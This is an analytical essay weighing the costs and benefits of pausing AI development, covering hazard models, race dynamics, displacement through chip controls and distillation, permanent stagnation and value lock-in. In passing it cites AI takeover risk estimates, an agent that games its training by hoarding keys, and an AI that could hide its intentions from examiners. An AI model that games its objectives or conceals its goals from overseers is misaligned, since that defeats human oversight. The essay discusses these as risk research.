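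During a pause, capability stops rising, which removes the danger from *k*, but the existing model still runs. A month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by *mA* − *c*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in that month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead and *c* is the month's exposure to the current model. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

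A pause in later months removes less risk, and from about month 16 it makes catastrophe more likely. By then the model is already dangerous to run, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

The benefit of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its computing power. If it moves the computing power it was using for capability research to safety research, it learns about twice as fast. The first month then saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until nearly month 17. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile just before month 15. A 12-month pause at the start, with the extra safety research, leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. Irving likewise told Reed that a pause of a few months should shift resources to safety, and that developers could use the time to adopt safer algorithms,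 even ones that run two to ten times slower.

These numbers follow from the judgments Gan put into the model. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan chose a value, 8.3% of all later hazard per month, that makes a 12-month pause at the start lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government limits it. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that a pause would work.

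The calculation is more useful for showing what its result depends on. The case for an early pause does not require a 75% risk. If the risk at full speed were 10% and safety research were just as productive, the first month of a pause would lower the risk to about 9.2%. That reduction is more than 100 times the monthly background risk implied by Ord's estimates. But if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because the developer would spend longer running risky models. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would add 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

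Gan also considers a regulator who wants to cap the hazard at about 5% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, but no policy can meet both limits if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

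### Pausing early or late

Early months are the most valuable in Gan's main scenario partly because lessons from weak models apply fully to stronger ones. If Irving is right about the change at human level, some of those lessons will be useless. Gan tests a case in which half the knowledge is lost as capability rises, while better models make safety research three times as productive. The best time to start a 12-month pause is then month 9, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from 30% with an immediate pause.

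Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason. Once developers have a system capable enough to matter, researchers can examine it directly and use it in their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach that capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying the system fully.

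The two models differ on whether people can safely keep a very powerful system while they study it. In Gan's model, running such a system is so dangerous that a pause near the end does harm. Bostrom's advice assumes that developers can contain the system and keep others from stealing it. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, doubts that they could. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them, because thieves could otherwise race ahead during a later pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, better security would take at least some months and possibly six to 12.

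Bostrom's advice to hurry also reflects the paper's focus on people now alive. In its simplest timing model, ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year takes the place of background risk. With a transition risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about eight months, whereas the same assumptions gave a totalist 32 years. A totalist can therefore accept the advice to go slowly once powerful systems exist without accepting the advice to build them quickly, unless safety research done before then is nearly useless.

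In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to this narrow focus because policymakers might act on the results, while Bostrom could disown them as mere calculations about one moral perspective. Häggström adds that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that launching superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

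The first complaint is about Bostrom's choice of topic, not a mistake in his model. The point about preferences is stronger, because Bostrom accounts for people's reluctance to risk their lives using health economics, not by asking them about AI. Consent is a separate requirement that no calculation of life expectancy can satisfy. But some people, particularly the old and the sick, would also die because of a long delay they did not agree to, so requiring consent does not automatically favour waiting.

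### How large the transition risk is

Recent estimates of the danger differ widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. Irving offers this as a rough figure, reflecting basic disagreements about AI that Irving does not expect anyone to settle before it is too late to change course.

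Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers proceed at full speed. In a lecture that Wells quotes in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He puts the risk over three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

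Christiano's numbers come close to the transition risk that the stopping rule requires, though none of these estimates is exactly that risk. Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace. If a takeover within that year would require superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% implies a transition risk above 30%. Gan cites lower estimates, including surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a risk of 5% to 10% and a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%.

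Sceptics question the reasoning behind the high risk estimates. Many arguments for AI takeover begin from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent may find power useful without seeking it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

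Thorstad finds the usual evidence too weak for that. In one example, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such cases often involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

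A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when pursuing a long task, and Irving's story about the racist poems is a reason for doubt. Thorstad's argument shows more convincingly that nobody has established a high risk than that the risk is low. It also helps explain why the estimates differ so much. The argument Thorstad examines has six steps, from the feasibility of powerful AI to the claim that losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, gets an overall probability of 26%. At 50% for each step, the overall probability is 1.6%.

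How much this disagreement matters depends on whose interests count. The table compares a totalist who accepts Ord's background risk with someone who uses Bostrom's simplest timing model for people now alive. Both assume that research removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year.

| Transition risk now | Wait for a totalist | Wait for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | None |
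| 5% | 19 years | None |
| 10% | 26 years | None |
| 20% | 32 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 41 years | 9 years |

For people now alive, waiting is worthwhile only if the transition risk is above about 19%, so it matters a lot whether Irving or the median researcher is right. The totalist should wait at any risk above about 0.7%. To persuade a totalist to launch now, a sceptic must therefore argue that the risk is below this threshold, that waiting would not make AI safer, or that waiting would create new dangers.

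The waits in the table also assume that people know how fast the risk is falling, but they don't. It therefore matters a lot whether development resumes by default when the evidence is unclear. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because "pause" implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. A moratorium protects better against restarting too early, but makes it more likely that development never restarts. Ord thinks transformative AI, which he defines as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the speed of scientific progress, is as likely to arrive after 2038 as before, but he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months.

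## Whether a delay moves development to less careful hands

A delay makes the transition to superintelligence safer only if the developers who use the extra time are also the ones who eventually launch it. If others keep working and launch it first, the risk depends on how careful they are. A delay can therefore be a mistake by longtermist standards if it causes displacement, the movement of slowed AI development to other developers, countries or hidden projects. Racing, in which developers take fewer precautions because they fear losing to a rival, can also make a delay a mistake.

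### The 2023 pause debate

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training more powerful models. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, and gave three reasons.

One objection to a pause was that alignment research would suffer. Researchers make progress by testing their methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose pointed out that before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study, they mostly produced theory that proved of little use. This objection is weaker now because a pause would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study, though they still could not test their methods on systems smarter than themselves.

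Belrose also feared a sudden jump in capability after a pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much stronger models as soon as it ended, and researchers would have little time to find and fix problems as the models improved. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause but only 2.3-fold during a three-year pause.

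Better algorithms could matter more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, three years of unrestricted research would have the same effect as a 23-fold increase in computing power, or about 50-fold once better chips are included. To avoid a large jump, even a short pause would have to restrict algorithmic research or require developers to resume in small steps.

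Belrose also argued that a pause would push AI development elsewhere. Illegal labs in countries that paused could rent computers abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety could work remotely for foreign companies. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI investment to get ahead. As their countries caught up, the pausing countries would feel pressure to resume quickly, making a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate, describes a similar problem among companies: those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause mainly holds back the most careful developers.

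Another participant objected that Belrose had wrongly assumed the pause would be temporary and limited to some countries. The proposal was for governments to regulate AI at home as a step towards stronger international limits. Belrose replied that a global agreement would probably never come. Anyone assessing a national pause therefore has to estimate how likely other countries are to join.

### Bostrom's list

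Bostrom's 2026 paper lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In several, development moves elsewhere or the race to build AI intensifies. Work might continue in secret or in less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might move it from civilian companies to the military, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at alignment. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Even an unsuccessful campaign might intensify the race by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

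If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may also ignore later warnings. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork, and a hostile campaign might lead AI companies to unite against their critics and marginalize researchers who worry about risk.

One reader of the paper replied that most of these items are straw men. The reader accepted that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to be. The reader added that AI companies were already resisting, so nobody could blame supporters of a pause for that resistance, and that people were already learning to live with weaker AI systems, which a pause would not remove. The reader also said that evasion and cheating would be signs of a failed pause, and that a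 successful one would stop progress in chips and algorithms too.

The points about timing are reasonable, but the reply about failure is not. Anyone who chooses a pause is choosing a policy that may fail, and if failure would put less careful developers in the lead, that possibility counts against the policy.

### Why rivals take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

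A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is better than losing to an equally careful rival by *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, *ε*, multiplied by the 1/*n* chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when

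*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own recklessness.

Teams take more risks when they know more about capability, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level can be at most its lead divided by *e*. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning that capability varies twice as much as safety.

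| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can sometimes make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than safety for winning, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. When *μ*, the importance of capability relative to safety, is 5 and the enmity between teams is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

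The model implies that a delay is dangerous if it shrinks the leader's advantage without making its system safer. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster. If a pause halves the lead, the risk rises to 70%. Agreements that reduce enmity or merge teams lower the risk. Inspections could make the race worse if they only reveal who is ahead, so they also need to stop teams from cutting back on safety.

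Every team in the model has to race, but real developers can stop. Carlsmith considers two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose you value a surviving world led by your country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.2, and a shared one at 0.6. If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to you, slightly more than the 0.5 you get by rushing. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and rushing is worth more because your country might build it first.

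If the rival reasons the same way, each country wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and a credible agreement could end the race without either side acting against its own interests. But if you valued the shared world at only 0.5, holding back would be worth 0.45 and you would rush no matter what the rival did, so the agreement would need enforcement. The agreement would also fail if one government did not believe in the danger, since that government might not want one at all.

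### One developer, one country or many

A single developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. It also moves little development elsewhere while the developer stays ahead, but he thinks any lead today is only a few months. After that, the nearest competitor takes the lead. This is probably another American company, which may be only slightly less careful. Carlsmith notes that a company could also drop out of the race, put more resources into safety research and share the results with those still in it.

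A national delay restricts every company in a country, so development can move only abroad, into hiding or into exempt government projects. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of data centres in the United States. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects such a ban to crash the AI market and argues that its supporters misjudge the politics, even if they are right about the risks. Companies could still use their existing data centres and might build new ones abroad, so some of the displaced development might stay with the same companies under looser rules.

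Other countries might also follow one country's example. *We're not ready*, an essay from the earlier debate, favoured a ban even with weak domestic enforcement and no progress yet on international enforcement, because it would show other governments how serious the threat was. The essay expressed very low confidence in this view.

How much time a national delay provides depends on how quickly a foreign rival can catch up. Using the eight-month estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a rival with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with 1% in about four and a half. The estimate has a range of five to 14 months, so the rival with 10% could take from about 17 months to nearly four years. Progress might be slower if a pause reduced AI research worldwide, or faster if AI systems did more of the research.

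A verified international delay would displace the least development, but the development it did displace would go to the least cooperative states and to secret projects. Inspectors can look for large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Algorithmic research is much easier to hide. Carlsmith points out that better algorithms also make any computing power that escapes the restrictions more dangerous. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

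Countries would also struggle to approve new systems together, because methods shown to evaluators might leak to a rival's secret project. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for when American and Chinese developers are equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

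An agreement may also become harder to enforce over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms could make later restraint difficult or even impossible. This counts against Bostrom's advice to pause late, because more developers would be able to ignore a late pause, even if researchers might learn more from it.

History gives some reason to think agreement is possible. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds that societies have delayed or given up a surprising variety of technologies, including some that once seemed strategically valuable and almost inevitable. It adds that these cases do not show that restraint would be easy or wise for AI.

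### Evidence from chip controls

Recent American measures give some indication of how much followers depend on leaders. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires an export licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its B200s.

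The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is late with its next flagship model. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

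These reports support the reply that a slowdown by the leaders would also slow their followers. Followers who learn from American models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving, and distillation alone is unlikely to take them far past a leader that has stopped. A government that paused its own companies could also restrict its rivals' access to chips. If a rival nine months behind progressed at half its usual speed, it would need 18 months to catch up with a paused leader.

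Followers can adapt, however. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Moonshot switched sources after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. So one company's restraint does little to slow followers if they can copy someone else. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. In late November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which the company says can match models with two to three trillion because of a new design.

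Computing power that Chinese companies lose may also go to their rivals. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. Such a shift would help the leaders in a race but would not slow AI development overall.

This evidence is indirect because the rule is only weeks old and American companies have not paused. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the US government and American companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the companies' defences against distillation. The restrictions could also increase enmity between the two countries, which, in the race model, makes developers less careful.

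### When displacement reverses the result

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on displacement. Suppose that the transition risk is 20% without a delay. A three-year national delay would lower it to 12% if the country's own companies still launched first, but a less careful foreign developer would run a 35% risk. If *y* is the chance that the foreign developer launches first because of the delay, the overall transition risk with the delay is

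12% × (1 − *y*) + 35% × *y*.

The risk with a delay equals 20% when *y*, the chance of displacement, is about 35%. If the chance of displacement is 20%, the risk falls to 16.6% and the delay is worthwhile. If it is 50%, the risk rises to 23.5%, and a totalist should oppose the delay, however long the future might be. Three years of background risk at Ord's rate would lower the break-even chance only slightly, to about 34%.

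On Carlsmith's figures, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up during this delay, but one with a hundredth could not. Chip controls might therefore determine whether the delay does good or harm. If they reduced the chance of displacement from 50% to 25%, the overall risk would be about 17.8%, and the delay would be worthwhile again.

Sharing safety research could have a similar effect even if it didn't prevent displacement. If it lowered the foreign developer's risk from 35% to 25%, the delay would be worthwhile as long as the chance of displacement was below about 62%. But the calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, and a rival that launched safely might still use its power to create a worse future.

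## Permanent stagnation and worse values after a delay

A delay could do lasting harm even if no rival gets ahead during it. Governments might never end the delay, leaving humanity in permanent stagnation. Or the delay might result in worse people or institutions being in charge when advanced AI arrives and makes their power permanent.

### How a pause could become indefinite

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, described three routes to a pause with no end date. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a ban they had meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or governments could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it.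 Barnett compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has been essentially flat since 1990.

Some other moratoriums have ended quickly. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and a 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous was also temporary. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests was followed by a 1963 treaty banning them, and nobody knows whether the bans on cloning will ever end.

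Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If developers had to prove a system was safe, they might need decades or even centuries, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Governments might also hesitate to lift a long pause for fear of the sudden jump in capability that Belrose predicted. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, would campaign to keep the ban. A reader of Katja Grace's essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) added that an agency created to stop a technology never has an incentive to allow it.

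In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. The estimate covered any legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end date. Barnett did not consider a truly permanent pause particularly plausible. The distinction matters enormously to a totalist because, leaving background risk aside, a 100-year pause removes one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, while a permanent one removes nearly all of it.

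In a 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent. A brief moratorium might become a ban in practice, or governments might keep extending it without ever formally making it permanent.

### Why a 1% chance of stagnation matters so much

As before, *p* and *p′* are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with a delay, here one that eventually ends. Let *s* be the chance that the delay never ends, and *g* the value of a stagnant future as a fraction of the value of a successful one. The delay is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*p′* + *sg* is greater than *p*, which means that

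*s* < (*p′* − *p*) / (*p′* − *g*).

The table gives the chance of permanent stagnation that would exactly cancel the benefit of a delay.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Stagnation is worth nothing | Stagnation is worth a tenth | Stagnation is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 90% to 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Rises from 90% to 95% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Rises from 50% to 51% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 100% |
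| Rises from 50% to 60% | 17% | 20% | 100% |

When survival is otherwise likely, a 1% chance of permanent stagnation cancels out a cut in catastrophe risk of about one percentage point, because both outcomes destroy nearly the same future. When the risk of catastrophe is 50%, stagnation has less expected value to destroy, so supporters of a delay can accept about a 2% chance of it for the same cut in risk. If stagnation is worth half as much as success, it is exactly as good as a launch with a 50% risk, so even a delay that was certain to become permanent would be no worse than launching.

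For most totalists *g* is close to zero. A stagnant civilization would still face background risk, and at Ord's rate of about 0.07 percentage points a year it would last about 1,400 years on average, just over a millionth of a billion-year future. Even if it eliminated all human-caused risk, leaving only Ord's natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, it would last about a million years, a thousandth of that future. Someone could still set *g* at a half if they expected a stagnant civilization to last as long as an advanced one and thought ordinary human lives were already about half as good as lives could be.

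The chance that a pause becomes permanent also affects how long it should last. In the earlier example, a totalist faced a 20% transition risk that fell by a tenth each year, and the best wait was 32 years. If each year of waiting also carries a 0.2% chance of making the pause permanent, the best wait falls to 20 years. The 0.2% figure is invented, and the true chance probably changes over time. It may be very small in the first year and rise as people get used to the ban.

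### Whether society would start again

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says a society that stopped AI would be very unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a burning man's refusal to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. "Forever is a long time," she writes, and people are unlikely to forget a technology that could do them so much good. She also asks why people today should trust themselves so much more than their successors to make this decision.

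*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), published later that month, takes the opposite view. Wolajacy argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward, Moore's law (the long-run fall in the price of computing) and the huge growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be hard to restart once a pause had scared investors away. A pause would therefore probably bring an AI winter, a long period without money or interest. The essay concludes that humanity may never have a better chance to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

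But an AI winter is different from permanent stagnation. If investment fell to a hundredth of its present level and the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing power after about 17 years as today's budget buys now. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, although cheaper chips might take longer to arrive because AI companies would be buying fewer of them. AI research went through winters in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. For the argument to trouble a totalist, the stagnation would have to be permanent, which would require a more lasting cause than a loss of investor confidence.

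Falling costs also make a permanent ban difficult to enforce. Barnett estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, technical progress could bring the price back down within roughly a decade. Any country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Barnett compared such countries to tax havens, which governments have repeatedly failed to prevent even though the rewards for becoming one are much smaller.

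He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance powers. This partly supports Grace, since a ban that is so hard to maintain is unlikely to last forever. But if the ban ends because someone evades it, the developer who restarts AI may be among the least careful. A pause that is easier to evade therefore carries more risk of displacement but less risk of permanence.

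Grace's argument is weaker against a world government of that kind, because a pause could become permanent without people forgetting about AI. Over several centuries, they might come to see a world without technological change as natural and desirable. A reader replied to Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, and that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that governments have grown greatly over the past two centuries. This shows that repressive states are common, but none has ever controlled the whole world.

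Humanity could also die out before it restarted AI development. At Ord's rate of background risk, the chance of this is about 1.4% if the pause would otherwise last 20 years on average, 6.5% if it would last a century, and 41% if it would last a thousand years. Even a society that was sure to restart within a few thousand years if it survived would probably lose most of its future. The stopping rule already includes this danger as background risk, so adding it to the risk of stagnation would count it twice.

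How likely a pause is to become permanent depends partly on its design. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses by a single company in which training resumes if other companies do not follow. The company would move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. This would keep some revenue coming in, so wolajacy's argument about lost momentum applies less to this kind of pause. Other plans would slow AI without stopping it, and these need not lead to stagnation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about a proposed slowdown under which life would still change faster than in any earlier period, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

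Other plans carry a greater risk that a pause becomes permanent. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes working for a global pause that would ideally last decades. Researchers might use the time to solve alignment or increase human intelligence, in which case success would end the pause. Alternatively, governments might "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Grace's expectation that people will eventually restart is less reassuring for a fortified pause, which is designed to remove the pressure to restart.

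### How values and institutions could become permanent

A temporary delay can still do permanent damage if it changes who holds power when a lock-in occurs. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two mechanisms that could cause a lock-in.

In one of these, AI enforces a set of institutions. Human regimes change because rulers die, their successors want different things and officials slowly reinterpret the rules. MacAskill and Assadi cite an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that an AI system with human-level general intelligence could avoid these changes. People would write a constitution for the AI to enforce. The AI would not age, its copies and backups could survive any single disaster or revolt, and it could check later versions of itself against the original for changes in how they interpreted the constitution. A government that dominated the world could use such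 a system to preserve its rule indefinitely.

This kind of lock-in would work only if the AI had the goals its makers intended. The alignment research that people hope to do during a delay would therefore make it easier for humans to achieve, as well as making an AI takeover less likely. So it matters who controls the results of the research, though this isn't a reason to avoid doing it.

The same mechanism also limits how long a pause is likely to last. A regime that banned advanced AI for everyone, including itself, would have to survive without the technology best able to preserve it. The danger is greater if the regime exempts itself. A reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* warned that a real pause might include an exemption giving the US National Security Agency the most advanced systems. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a legal duty to stop anyone else from building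 it, would have much of what it needed to make its power permanent.

The other mechanism is the initial division of space between groups. Distance already favours a star system's defender, and MacAskill and Assadi add that the defender could surround itself with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the system's resources if attacked. If defence is that easy, each group could keep the systems it was first to settle, along with its values and form of government.

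Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, thinks space settlement could begin within decades of human-level AI, because AI would speed up research and manufacturing. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, so that people do not divide them too early. But Moorhouse doubts that binding space treaties would hold (*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*). If he is right, the balance of power on Earth when settlement begins could matter more than any agreement governments have made about space.

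Power gained before either mechanism exists could still become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for only ten years at first, but uses that time to secure another 20, during which advanced AI arrives. Similarly, a ten-year pause could permanently affect values even if, in ordinary times, its effects would fade within a few generations.

### Who would hold power after a delay

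Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay assumes that the civilization that eventually settles space will be just as valuable if it starts later. Barnett called this assumption weak. He argued that if human values are so fragile that an AI could easily get them wrong, then long periods of cultural and biological change could also make them worse. This is a strong objection to a delay of a million years, but ordinary cultural change over ten years is likely to be slight, so the greater concern with a pause that short is what governments would do to enforce it.

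Barnett feared that a regime strict enough to sustain a long pause would leave distrust and corruption behind. He cited East Germany, where people are still considerably more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after communist rule ended. Voting habits are only mild evidence about the legacy of a police state, but they suggest that institutions can shape a culture for decades. That could be long enough to affect which values are locked in, if a lock-in came soon after the pause.

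Another reason for concern does not depend on enforcement. If the people who now lead AI development are better than most of those who have held power in the past, a delay that reshuffles power at random will probably make things worse. Someone who thinks the present race favours reckless or power-hungry people should expect such a delay to improve things. The pause would also affect who held power afterwards, since officials who had controlled the world's computers for ten years would be well placed to keep doing so.

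The main reason for optimism is that a delay would give people more time to think. MacAskill and Assadi want widespread moral reflection and debate before any lock-in, possibly with help from AI systems that can produce new ethical arguments. They also want humble and morally motivated people to design any institutions that become permanent. A participant in the *Better Futures* thread suggested that a pause would give people time to make AI better at philosophy and to persuade AI companies to take these questions seriously. More people might be working on these questions when development resumed.

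But time for reflection is useful only if people use it to reflect and those in power respond to what they conclude. A delay spent mainly on enforcing the ban, or on a contest over who should control AI afterwards, would leave little room for moral progress. A society that punished dissent would also be less likely to discover that its values were wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 92% but has a 1% chance of never ending. It also has a 5% chance of creating emergency powers that AI later makes permanent, which would make the future 20% less valuable. If a stagnant future is worth nothing, the expected value with the pause is 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.99, or about 0.902, slightly better than the 0.900 without it. If the chance of permanent emergency powers is 10% instead, the expected value falls to about 0.893, and the pause does more harm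 than good. But if moral reflection during the pause also made the surviving future 2% better, the expected value would rise to about 0.910.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But supporters of the pause should explain both how much risk it would remove and how its emergency powers would end.

### Pausing now or near human level

People who agree that the world should pause AI at some point disagree about when. One participant in the *Better Futures* thread was surprised that MacAskill favours waiting to pause until AI reaches human level. The participant argues that the early part of the transition may offer many chances to improve the future, which people would lose for good without an immediate pause.

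In reply, one writer defends the later date, guessing that a pause would be perhaps ten times as beneficial if AI were already capable enough to help with the work. The writer prefers an international pause in two years to one now. Pausing shortly after GPT-4's release, the writer says, would have achieved almost nothing useful, and the writer shares Bostrom's worry that a fruitless early pause could discourage a later one. For the same total delay, the writer would rather slow AI down gradually than stop it, so that researchers could deal with alignment problems as they appeared.

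If the factor of ten is right, waiting is better unless it reduces the chance of achieving a pause by more than 90% or a catastrophe is likely to come first. But the estimate is one person's tentative guess, and it depends on how much AI would help with moral and strategic questions.

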